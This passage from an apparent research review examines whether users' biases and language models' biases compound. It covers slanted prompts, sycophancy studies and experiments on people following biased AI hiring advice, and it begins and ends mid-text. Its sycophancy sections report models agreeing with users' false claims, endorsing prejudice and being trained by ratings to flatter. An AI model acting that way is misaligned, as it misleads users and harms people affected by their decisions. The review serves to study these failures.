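| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | −0.101 | 0.330 | +0.037 | −0.064 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | +0.019 | 0.378 | −0.020 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | +0.025 | 0.467 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
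| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | +0.046 | 0.407 | −0.007 | +0.040 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | +0.052 | 0.470 | −0.018 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | +0.058 | 0.372 | −0.028 | +0.030 |

(Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The total effect was positive in six of the eight models, but the presence effect accounted for most or all of it in each of the six. Biased content significantly lowered the score in five models and significantly raised it only in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Where biased content lowered the score, the model's own bias was weaker with a biased user than with a neutral one, which is the opposite of compounding.

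Users also did not generally pass on their particular bias. In Llama 3.1 8B, the content effect averaged −0.020 when the message and the problem involved the same bias and −0.026 when they involved different ones, a difference well within chance (p = 0.79). The other models showed no general same-bias effect either. The planning fallacy was an exception. In at least seven of the eight models, messages from over-optimistic planners raised it more than other biased messages did.

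Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious bias in the prompt triggers caution that models learned in training, while an optimistic schedule doesn't trigger it because it doesn't look like a bias. If they are right, the study probably understates the effect of ordinary prompts, because it used only messages with an obvious bias. Three judge models rated each message, and the researchers kept it only if the intended bias was clearly stronger than any other and most of the judges could name it without seeing the label. Few real users write prompts that would meet these criteria. The recruiter's slanted question, for example, is closer to the optimistic schedule.

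Another problem is that both answers used in the score follow the same user message. If a biased message pushed both equally far in the wrong direction, the user would get worse advice, but the score might hardly change. An appendix describes a simpler rule that gives 0 for the unbiased choice, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 1 for the biased one. This objection would be weaker if the published figures come from that rule. Taking absolute values also means that a conversation that only made the answers more erratic could raise the average.

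All eight models date from 2024, and the test covered a single exchange in English. The results can't show how current models behave or what happens over a long conversation.

A weakness of earlier work is that it lacks a neutral message. In *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, Sun and Kok (2024) added sentences to the end of test questions and measured the drop in accuracy. Most of these sentences stated an opinion, but one said that a recent news article had made the claim, so it was likely to be true. On 300 questions about whether a sentence about sport was plausible, the news-article sentence lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 82% to 80.7%, GPT-3.5's from 79.7% to 78%, and that of Vicuna, a small open model, from 63% to 53%.

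Sun and Kok compared these results with those for the question alone, so some of the drop may come from adding any text. Another of their tests supports this suspicion, because scores fell even when they only repeated the letter of one answer option, as in "(A)(A)(A)(A)", which gives no reason to choose it. GPT-3.5 lost 17 points, far more than it lost from the news article, while GPT-4 lost about 4.

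### What people type

The experiments above used prompts that researchers or models wrote, so they can't show whether biased people write biased prompts. The best evidence on that comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025). They call a search narrow if its wording leans towards a particular answer, such as "caffeine health risks". They asked 768 people about their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then asked for a search term to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were narrow. The direction in which terms leaned correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs on every topic (0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match).

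The link was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 people each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed. A user can evidently slant a question without meaning to, and would then have no reason to distrust the answer.

Leung and Urminsky also tested whether a slanted query to a chatbot affects what people believe after reading the answer. They randomly assigned 774 people to read GPT-3.5's response to one of two opposite queries, for example "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Although the responses acknowledged the other side, readers' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart, in the direction of the query.

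Another of their studies combined both steps, using Google. Among people who chose their own search terms, each extra point of prior belief about caffeine predicted 0.64 points of belief after the search. The wording of the search accounted for only 0.045 of that, or about 7%. When everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", the figure fell from 0.64 to 0.55. People's wording therefore helped to preserve their beliefs, but it explained little of the link between what they believed before and after the search.

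Chatbots may draw out more of this slant than search engines do. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a contested policy with either a web search or a chat system that ran on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of documents. On average, the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view exceeded the share that went against it by 1.5 percentage points with web search and by 15 to 16 with chat. People may express themselves more fully in a conversation and so reveal more of their views. But about three-quarters of all queries took neither side, and the chat users' essays were no more one-sided than those of the web searchers. Their stated attitudes didn't shift measurably either, although they later favoured an article on their own side more strongly.

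In a second experiment, with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave the chat system an opinion. Users wrote more one-sided queries when its opinion matched theirs. The experiment comes close to testing for compounding because it varies the model's bias and measures the user's. But the survey had no neutral option, so everyone counted as having an opinion. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the system would have affected neutral users just as much.

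Few studies have looked at the prompts people write about social groups. One of the policies in Sharma and colleagues' experiment was federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, but a query about funding is weak evidence of how its writer sees immigrants. Leung and Urminsky came closer when they had 793 people write chatbot queries about age and mental ability. Those who got a deliberately broad answer had a more positive view afterward of how mental abilities change with age (3.98, against 3.40 for those who got a narrow one). The study compared two kinds of answer, but it did not compare people with more and less prejudice against the old.

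The largest collection of real prompts comes from image generation. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, searched 1.8 million prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion on Discord, a chat platform. Words like "beautiful" and "sexy" were typical of prompts for pictures of women, and "masculine" and "bearded" of prompts for pictures of men. Users put these stereotypes into the prompts before the model drew anything. But the data don't show who the users were or what they believed, and people on the platform often reuse one another's work, so they may have picked up stock phrases there. To find out whether prejudiced people write prompts that bring out a model's prejudice, researchers would need to measure people's prejudice first and then collect their prompts, and none of these studies did both.

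## How models come to agree with the user's opinions

Suppose the recruiter stops hinting and tells the chatbot what she thinks: "Mothers who come back from a long break rarely catch up. Is this applicant a risk?" The model is being sycophantic if it says yes because she holds that opinion rather than because the evidence supports it.

Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because users are often right. Some early tests avoided this problem by using plainly false claims. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), models rejected sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when no user opinion was given, but tended to agree with them when the user said they were correct. Few real opinions are that easy to mark as wrong, so researchers can instead present the same question as coming from users with opposite views and see whether the model's answer changes.

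### How training can reward agreement

The usual explanation is that people taught models to agree, through the ratings that developers collect for RLHF. It has three steps:

1. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, because these are pleasant or because the raters don't know that they are wrong.
2. The preference model, which learns to predict the ratings, therefore gives agreeable answers higher scores.
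3. Training the chatbot towards high scores then makes it agree more, even in conversations that no rater has seen.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested each step. For the first, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from one of Anthropic's sets of human ratings on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was. They then predicted the raters' choices with

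P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much raters care about the feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

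For the second step, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and examined how the preference model behind Claude 2 scored different replies to them. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be due more to the endorsement's detail than to its agreement with the user, since the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, although on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters showed a similar pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

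The evidence for the third step is mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: giving flattering feedback on arguments the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

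More recent work weakens the first step further. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human ratings and separated cases where the user was right from cases where she wasn't. In the Anthropic ratings, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was valid.

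The three sets differed most when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, Anthropic's raters favoured it by 3.4, and the Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Human ratings can therefore teach a model to endorse a user's bad judgement, depending on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on these ratings, so it remains unknown how much they would affect a finished chatbot.

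Developers also use language models as judges in place of people, and a judge's instructions can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" the user's views. For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that emphasised its opposite. The models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training. But the researchers had picked values that were likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and among values picked at random, some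 increased it and others reduced it.

Preference models still reward agreement. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where they initially favoured the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

### Where the opinion takes effect inside a model

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal record of what should come next. Researchers can read this record partway through to see which answer is most likely at that point.

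Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about 7 billion weights multiple-choice questions along with a user's incorrect opinion. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates how often the opinion displaced a correct answer, because small models get many of these questions wrong without it. Llama 3.1 8B favored the correct answer and the user's answer roughly equally through the first half of its layers. It then favored the user's answer, and never developed the strong preference for the correct answer that it showed when nobody stated an opinion.

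Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the opinion takes effect earlier than this. They used questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after hearing the user's view. They ran each question both ways, copied the model's internal state at one layer from the run without an opinion into the run with one, and measured how far the correct answer recovered:

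recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion).

Δ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the user's answer. The subscripts refer to the run with the copied state, the run with the opinion and the run without the opinion. A recovery of 0 means copying the layer made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the correct answer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery started at about layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until layer 17. The opinion had therefore entered the model's record before the model had an answer to override, and it influenced which answer the model retrieved. A few attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, were responsible for most of this effect. Switching them off removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. In the other two models, also small, the effect was spread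 over more heads.

The same heads were active when the user described the answer without naming it, and when she gave her opinion only after the model had answered. When she just asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer instead. At least in these models, agreeing with an opinion and backing down when questioned are therefore partly separate processes, and a fix for one may not fix the other.

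Who the user claims to be seems to have little effect on these mechanisms. Wang and colleagues had some users claim to be beginners and others professors, which changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found much the same in 14 open-weight models, using 42,608 factual questions and 21 ways of expressing each opinion. Claims of expertise, pressure on the model and statements about who would evaluate whom made little difference, while how sure the user sounded mattered more.

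The wording with by far the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut average accuracy from about 57% to 28%. As Seo and colleagues acknowledge, however, the question literally asks what the group thinks, which the user has just stated. The next most effective wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field and lowered accuracy by 16 points.

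Averaged across topics, correct opinions from users fixed 52.8% of these models' wrong answers, while wrong opinions spoiled 19.5% of their right ones. A tendency to defer therefore helps users when they know the subject and harms them when they are confidently mistaken. Larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions.

### Stated beliefs and direct instructions

Questions with a known answer are of little use for studying how models respond on politics or morals. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of question, with 160 prompts on ten topics that ranged from abortion to the angles of a triangle. They put each prompt to six models ten times and tested three of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, for 14,400 responses in all. They found that more reasoning made almost no difference.

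Every prompt began with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. Half also told the model to focus on evidence that supported the user's view, or on evidence that challenged it. The other half gave no such instruction and asked whether the belief, or its opposite, was true.

The baseline for both halves is 50%. A model that always answers that gravity makes objects fall will agree with every user who believes this and disagree with every user who denies it. Since the study has equal numbers of both, a model that ignores what users believe will agree with half the users, whatever its own position. Likewise, a model with a fixed answer will happen to comply with half of the instructions.

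| Model | Followed the instruction | Agreed with the stated belief | Disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% | 52.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% | 48.3% |

Instructions had a large effect on the models' answers, while users' stated beliefs had a small one. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano agreed with users' stated beliefs significantly more than half the time. By topic, the rate at which models followed instructions ranged from 62.7% for climate change to 84.4% for the French Revolution. Agreement with stated beliefs ranged from 42.7% for the French Revolution to 56.5% for the Second World War, where it was significantly above 50%. It was also significantly above 50% for LGBT rights (56.4%), freedom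 of speech (56.1%) and climate change (54.0%).

Following an instruction differs from sycophancy. A model that obeys a request to challenge the user disagrees with her, and a user who asks only for supporting evidence should expect a one-sided answer. She has less reason to expect one if she only mentions her view. But the model also obeyed on matters of fact. When a user denied that gravity makes objects fall, the model supported her in one response by pointing out that general relativity doesn't treat gravity as a force.

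The 50% baseline is weak because a model can decline to take sides. Gemini did so in 7.6% of its responses to stated beliefs. When it took a side, it agreed with the user 54% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 Nano. On abortion, the models agreed in 50.8% of cases and disagreed in only 39.6%, yet the study counts this as no effect. However, its significance tests treat ten runs of the same prompt as independent evidence. The result for each topic rests on only eight different prompts about stated beliefs, so the small differences between topics may not appear with other wordings.

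An earlier study found much more agreement, partly because it had no such baseline. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) sent five chatbots 333 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism, adapted from tweets. On average, the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22. But 199 of the opinions were in favour of their topic and 134 were against, so a chatbot that always took the favourable side would have had a ratio of 1.49 without following its users. The average is well above that, but the lowest ratio is only slightly above it. Two of the five chatbots were small and dated even at the time.

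Neither study gave the models any information about the user beyond one opinion, but many chatbots now keep notes on the people who use them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular fictional user and designed to draw inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

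Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. If models treat real users the same way, they are least likely to correct the people who most resist correction. This complicates the two-by-two test for compounding, which relies on researchers being able to set the model's bias separately from the user's, because a sycophantic model's bias varies with the user.

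### What agreement does to people

People often consult chatbots about their own behaviour, where flattery is tempting and there is no set of correct answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Models that judged a person's behaviour wrong in an independent assessment often did not say so when replying to that person. When responding to opinions, they tended to soften disagreement into partial agreement rather than switch sides, so a test that counts only full reversals would miss most of this sycophancy.

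Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied the consequences of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in 2026. Participants received advice about a conflict with another person from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those advised by the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. One possible reason, which the researchers treat as exploratory, is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Willingness to make amends is only an intention, and people don't always act on their intentions.

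In two of the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Users who like being agreed with have little reason to seek a second opinion. Developers also collect user ratings for RLHF, so the people whose judgement suffers may be rewarding the model for agreeing with them.

It is less clear whether agreement changes political attitudes. Sharma, Liao and Xiao found no measurable shift, but their chat system was not designed to agree with users. Participants asked more one-sided questions when the system shared their opinion, so agreement may affect what people ask next even if their stated positions stay the same. This could happen many times in a long conversation.

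### Agreement with prejudice

None of these results shows that models agree with prejudice. Developers train models to avoid bigotry but have no similar reason to train them to resist a user's view of the French Revolution. A model may also sympathize with a user who quarrels with a friend but not with one who insults an ethnic group.

Adas and colleagues' item on LGBT rights is the closest thing to a direct test. The overall agreement rate of 56.4% is misleading because the models answered the two groups of users very differently. The models agreed 99% of the time when users said that LGBT people should have equal rights in all areas of life. When users said that they should not, the models agreed 17% of the time, disagreed 73% of the time and otherwise took no side. Stated opposition therefore raised the share of answers against equal rights from about 1% to 17%.

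Most answers did not agree with the prejudice, but 17% did, which is a lot for such a blunt statement. Some of this may be scoring error. When users correctly said that gravity makes objects fall, 20% of answers were counted as disagreement, probably because a yes or no is ambiguous after a question such as "Does gravity not cause objects to fall toward Earth?" Scoring error is a weaker explanation here, since almost no answers to supporters of equal rights were counted as disagreement. Most models may also never have agreed with opponents of equal rights. Each model supplied a sixth of the answers, so a single model that always agreed with them would produce about 17%.

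When instructed to support or challenge a user's view, the models were apparently more willing to argue against equal rights for users who favoured equal rights than for users who opposed them. With users who opposed equal rights, the models followed instructions 50.4% of the time, roughly the rate expected if they always refused to support that view and always agreed to challenge it. With users who favoured equal rights, they followed instructions 76.8% of the time. Even if they accepted every request to support that view, they must also have accepted at least half of the requests to challenge it, which meant arguing against equal rights.

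In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) tested whether telling a model to be agreeable makes its output more prejudiced. Roy gave a Mistral model sycophantic and neutral prompts about topics such as race, gender and religion, then had four other models judge which responses were biased. They flagged a larger share of the responses to sycophantic prompts in every category, and some of the most biased responses were about gender and race. Only one model generated the text, and the judges may miss the same biases it does or react to an agreeable tone. The prompts also pushed the model to go along with biased views, so they are more like Adas and colleagues' instructions than like a user mentioning an opinion in passing.

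In an example from Nehring and colleagues, a user wrote that feminists are unstable and get very agitated by criticism, and Godel, one of the older chatbots, agreed without being pushed. ChatGPT, by contrast, rejected a sweeping claim that religious people do not acknowledge scientific discoveries. Two examples can't show how often chatbots agree with users, but they suggest that early chatbots varied a great deal.

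A prejudiced recruiter is more likely to say that she wants someone who can "give the job their full attention" than to say that she opposes equal rights. Some evidence suggests that models handle such coded language less well than open prejudice. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared the stereotypes that language models showed when a prompt named African Americans with those they showed when the only clue was text in African American English. When the prompt named African Americans, the stereotypes were more positive than those that people have reported in surveys. When the dialect was the only clue, they were more negative, and most closely resembled the stereotypes that Americans reported in the 1930s.

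The models showed those hidden stereotypes without any user having expressed a view for them to agree with. The models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-4, are also old. But the finding shows that a model can avoid prejudice when a group is named and still show it when the cue is indirect. Weerasekara and colleagues' results suggest a similar pattern for errors of reasoning, since over-optimistic plans made the matching error worse but more obvious biases generally did not.

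Researchers could test this more directly by giving a model one set of applications and varying only what the recruiter says about mothers. She could insult them, say outright that they make poor employees, remark that the team needs people without other commitments, or say nothing. Researchers could compare how each remark changed the model's ratings of mothers and of equally qualified applicants without children. Legitimate requirements, such as evening shifts, would need to stay the same in every version, because a model that takes them into account is following the job description, not the recruiter's prejudice. If mothers' ratings held steady after the insult but dropped after the remark about commitments, tests that rely on blunt statements would be underestimating how often models go along with the prejudice recruiters actually express.

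## What biased users do with biased advice

After a chatbot produces a shortlist, the recruiter still chooses whom to interview. Her bias and the model's both affect that choice, and their combined effect depends on how she treats advice.

If recruiters show automation bias, their own preferences matter less once they see a recommendation. A recruiter who prefers men and a colleague with no preference will both accept most of the machine's list, so the joint effect of the two biases will be smaller than their sum. If recruiters show algorithm aversion, the advice barely changes their choices, and the interviews reflect their existing preferences. Selective adherence could make the two biases compound. A recruiter who prefers men would accept a list of men and overrule a list of women, so advice that favours men would influence her more than it would influence her neutral colleague.

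Some invented figures show how these predictions differ in the two-by-two test. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and an equally qualified woman. Without advice, neutral recruiters choose the man 50% of the time and biased recruiters 60%. Both groups then receive advice that favours the man in every pair.

| If recruiters show | Neutral recruiters choose the man | Biased recruiters choose the man | Interaction |
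|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 90% | 91% | −9 points |
| Algorithm aversion | 52% | 62% | 0 |
| Selective adherence | 60% | 80% | +10 points |

An interaction of zero doesn't prove algorithm aversion, because advice could move everyone by the same large amount. An experiment therefore has to measure both how far advice moves people on average and whether it moves biased people further, which few experiments do.

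### Advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments. In each, participants acted as board members of a school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The researchers described the score as 95% accurate. They told some participants that an algorithm had produced it and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

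Most participants believed the written evaluation over the score. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, and 11.9% did so when it came from consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as trusting an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice, and by that definition they found none. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines an earlier experiment in which researchers labelled identical advice as human or AI, and finds that people revised their beliefs in similar ways under both labels.

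The second experiment also tested selective adherence by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, for some participants and a Dutch one for others. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch name. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which the researchers had planned because they had predicted the direction.

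Nearly all of this difference came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score. They dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 12.9% of the time and the Dutch teacher 6.2%. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% (22 of 189) and 10.6% (23 of 216). The contrast between consultants and algorithm could itself be due to chance, so it doesn't show that algorithms protect anyone from prejudice. But the experiment provides very little evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm's advice.

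In the third experiment, the pattern reversed. Among 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, 5.0% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. They were also less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). The experiment took place in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud.

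Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. A third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the preference for consultants was small and could have been due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that civil servants answering a survey from a government-linked panel may instead have wanted to appear unprejudiced. They found selective adherence in only one of the two samples in which they tested for it.

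Even that result has another explanation. The Moroccan name always belonged to the teacher with the lowest score. A participant who wanted to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score would have produced the same pattern without giving the advice extra weight. Ruling this out would have required giving the Moroccan name to a high-scoring teacher as well, or showing some participants no scores.

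Some evidence comes from real court decisions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial release decisions. Judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to overrule a similar score for a Black one. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the cases, which court records can't rule out.

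Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) varied the advice and also measured each participant's attitudes in *Michael is better than Mehmet*. They asked 260 German speakers, most with no experience of personnel work, to test a supposed hiring algorithm. For each of two jobs, participants saw eight male applicants, each with a photograph, a name, a short career history and a score out of 100. Participants could change the scores with a slider. In the fair version, equally qualified applicants had nearly equal scores. In the biased version, Turkish applicants scored 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection.

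Participants made slightly larger changes to the biased scores than to the fair ones. Across the whole sample, they tended to lower the German applicants' scores and raise the Turkish applicants'. Many did so without identifying the pattern. When the researchers asked directly, 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores said the algorithm favoured Germans. Of the 130 who saw fair scores, 15 said the same, which suggests that some of the 54 were guessing.

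To test selective adherence, the researchers compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the total size of each participant's changes in each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant, and it was weak (−0.156). Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach conclude that participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people relied less on the algorithm. There are several reasons to doubt this:

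- Six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.
- The total ignores the direction of the changes, so a participant who pushed Turkish applicants' scores even lower would count as relying less on the algorithm.
- The p-value fits a calculation on all 260 participants, half of whom saw fair scores.

They also report that people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias. The effect was small, and this analysis also seems to include participants who had no bias to notice. The statistical model classified 73.5% of people correctly, which is no better than guessing that nobody had noticed a bias towards Germans, since 191 of the 260 reported none. If the effect were reliable, it would matter a great deal, because the people whose prejudice matched the AI's bias would be the least able to correct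 it.

### How far biased advice moves people

People sometimes follow biased advice very closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 adults in the United States completed 1,526 usable hiring exercises. In each exercise, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were equally qualified men, two of them White and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two applicants from one racial group and one from the other.

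Each participant first did an exercise without advice, then three more in random order, one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers measured how often three real language models preferred White applicants, and the moderate version either copied or reversed those rates. The severe version recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Some participants hired for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and others for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper.

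The table shows how often the AI favoured White applicants and how often participants chose two White applicants and one other, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
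| Moderate, reversed | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, for the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Each set of three choices included at least one applicant from each group, so the rise from 49.3% to 90.4% doesn't mean that nine in ten of the people chosen were White. The effect on individual applicants was still large, given that participants were free to ignore the recommendations. For a White applicant to a high-status job, severely biased advice in his favour raised the chance of an interview from about 75% to 95%. For an equally qualified applicant from the other group, it lowered the chance from about 75% to 55%.

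On average, participants followed biased advice even when it contradicted a stereotype. For high-status jobs, severely biased advice in favour of White applicants moved choices towards them by 41 percentage points. Severely biased advice against White applicants moved choices away from them by 40 points, even though it contradicted the usual association between White people and high status.

Wilson and colleagues also gave participants an IAT on race and social status and asked them to rate each group's competence. In an exploratory analysis, neither score helped predict participants' choices, alone or in combination with the advice. People with stronger stereotypes therefore didn't measurably follow biased advice more than others did, which counts against the idea that user bias and model bias compound each other.

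This is weak evidence, however. The analysis removed variables one by one if the model did better without them, a method the researchers themselves say is unsuitable for testing hypotheses. With about three usable exercises per person, the analysis could easily have missed a modest interaction. Participants may also have had little bias for the advice to combine with, since those hiring for high-status jobs without advice favoured each group about equally often, although individual preferences could have cancelled out in that average.

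Some participants took the IAT before the hiring exercises rather than after. Wilson and colleagues report that this could make people 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) goes further and states that bias fell by 13%. The effect of task order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but no individual comparison was significant, so the 13% is only a trend. The significant result also didn't involve the AI's advice, so taking the test first may have changed whom people favoured without making them better at resisting biased advice.

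### When preferences and advice act together

The most informative test of whether user bias and model bias compound comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) examines whether human oversight, which EU law requires for some AI systems, prevents discrimination in hiring and lending.

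To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained random forests, classifiers that combine many simple decision trees, to predict who would do well. The discriminatory version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the fair version left out gender and nationality.

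Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had the fair version and a third had the discriminatory version. Before choosing, everyone said which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered. Those with an AI then saw its preferences in the same format, and the researchers told them plainly whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

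Participants made little use of the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so they showed algorithm aversion. They were no more willing to follow the fair version than the discriminatory one.

Even this limited use changed who benefited. Without AI, participants favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair version and reversed with the discriminatory version, which itself strongly favoured men. The discriminatory version also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality. Professionals can therefore make more discriminatory choices because of an AI that they distrust and often overrule.

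The participants' own preferences also affected their choices. For gender, the analysis amounts to fitting a straight line for each group:

chance of choosing the woman = a + b × preference for women.

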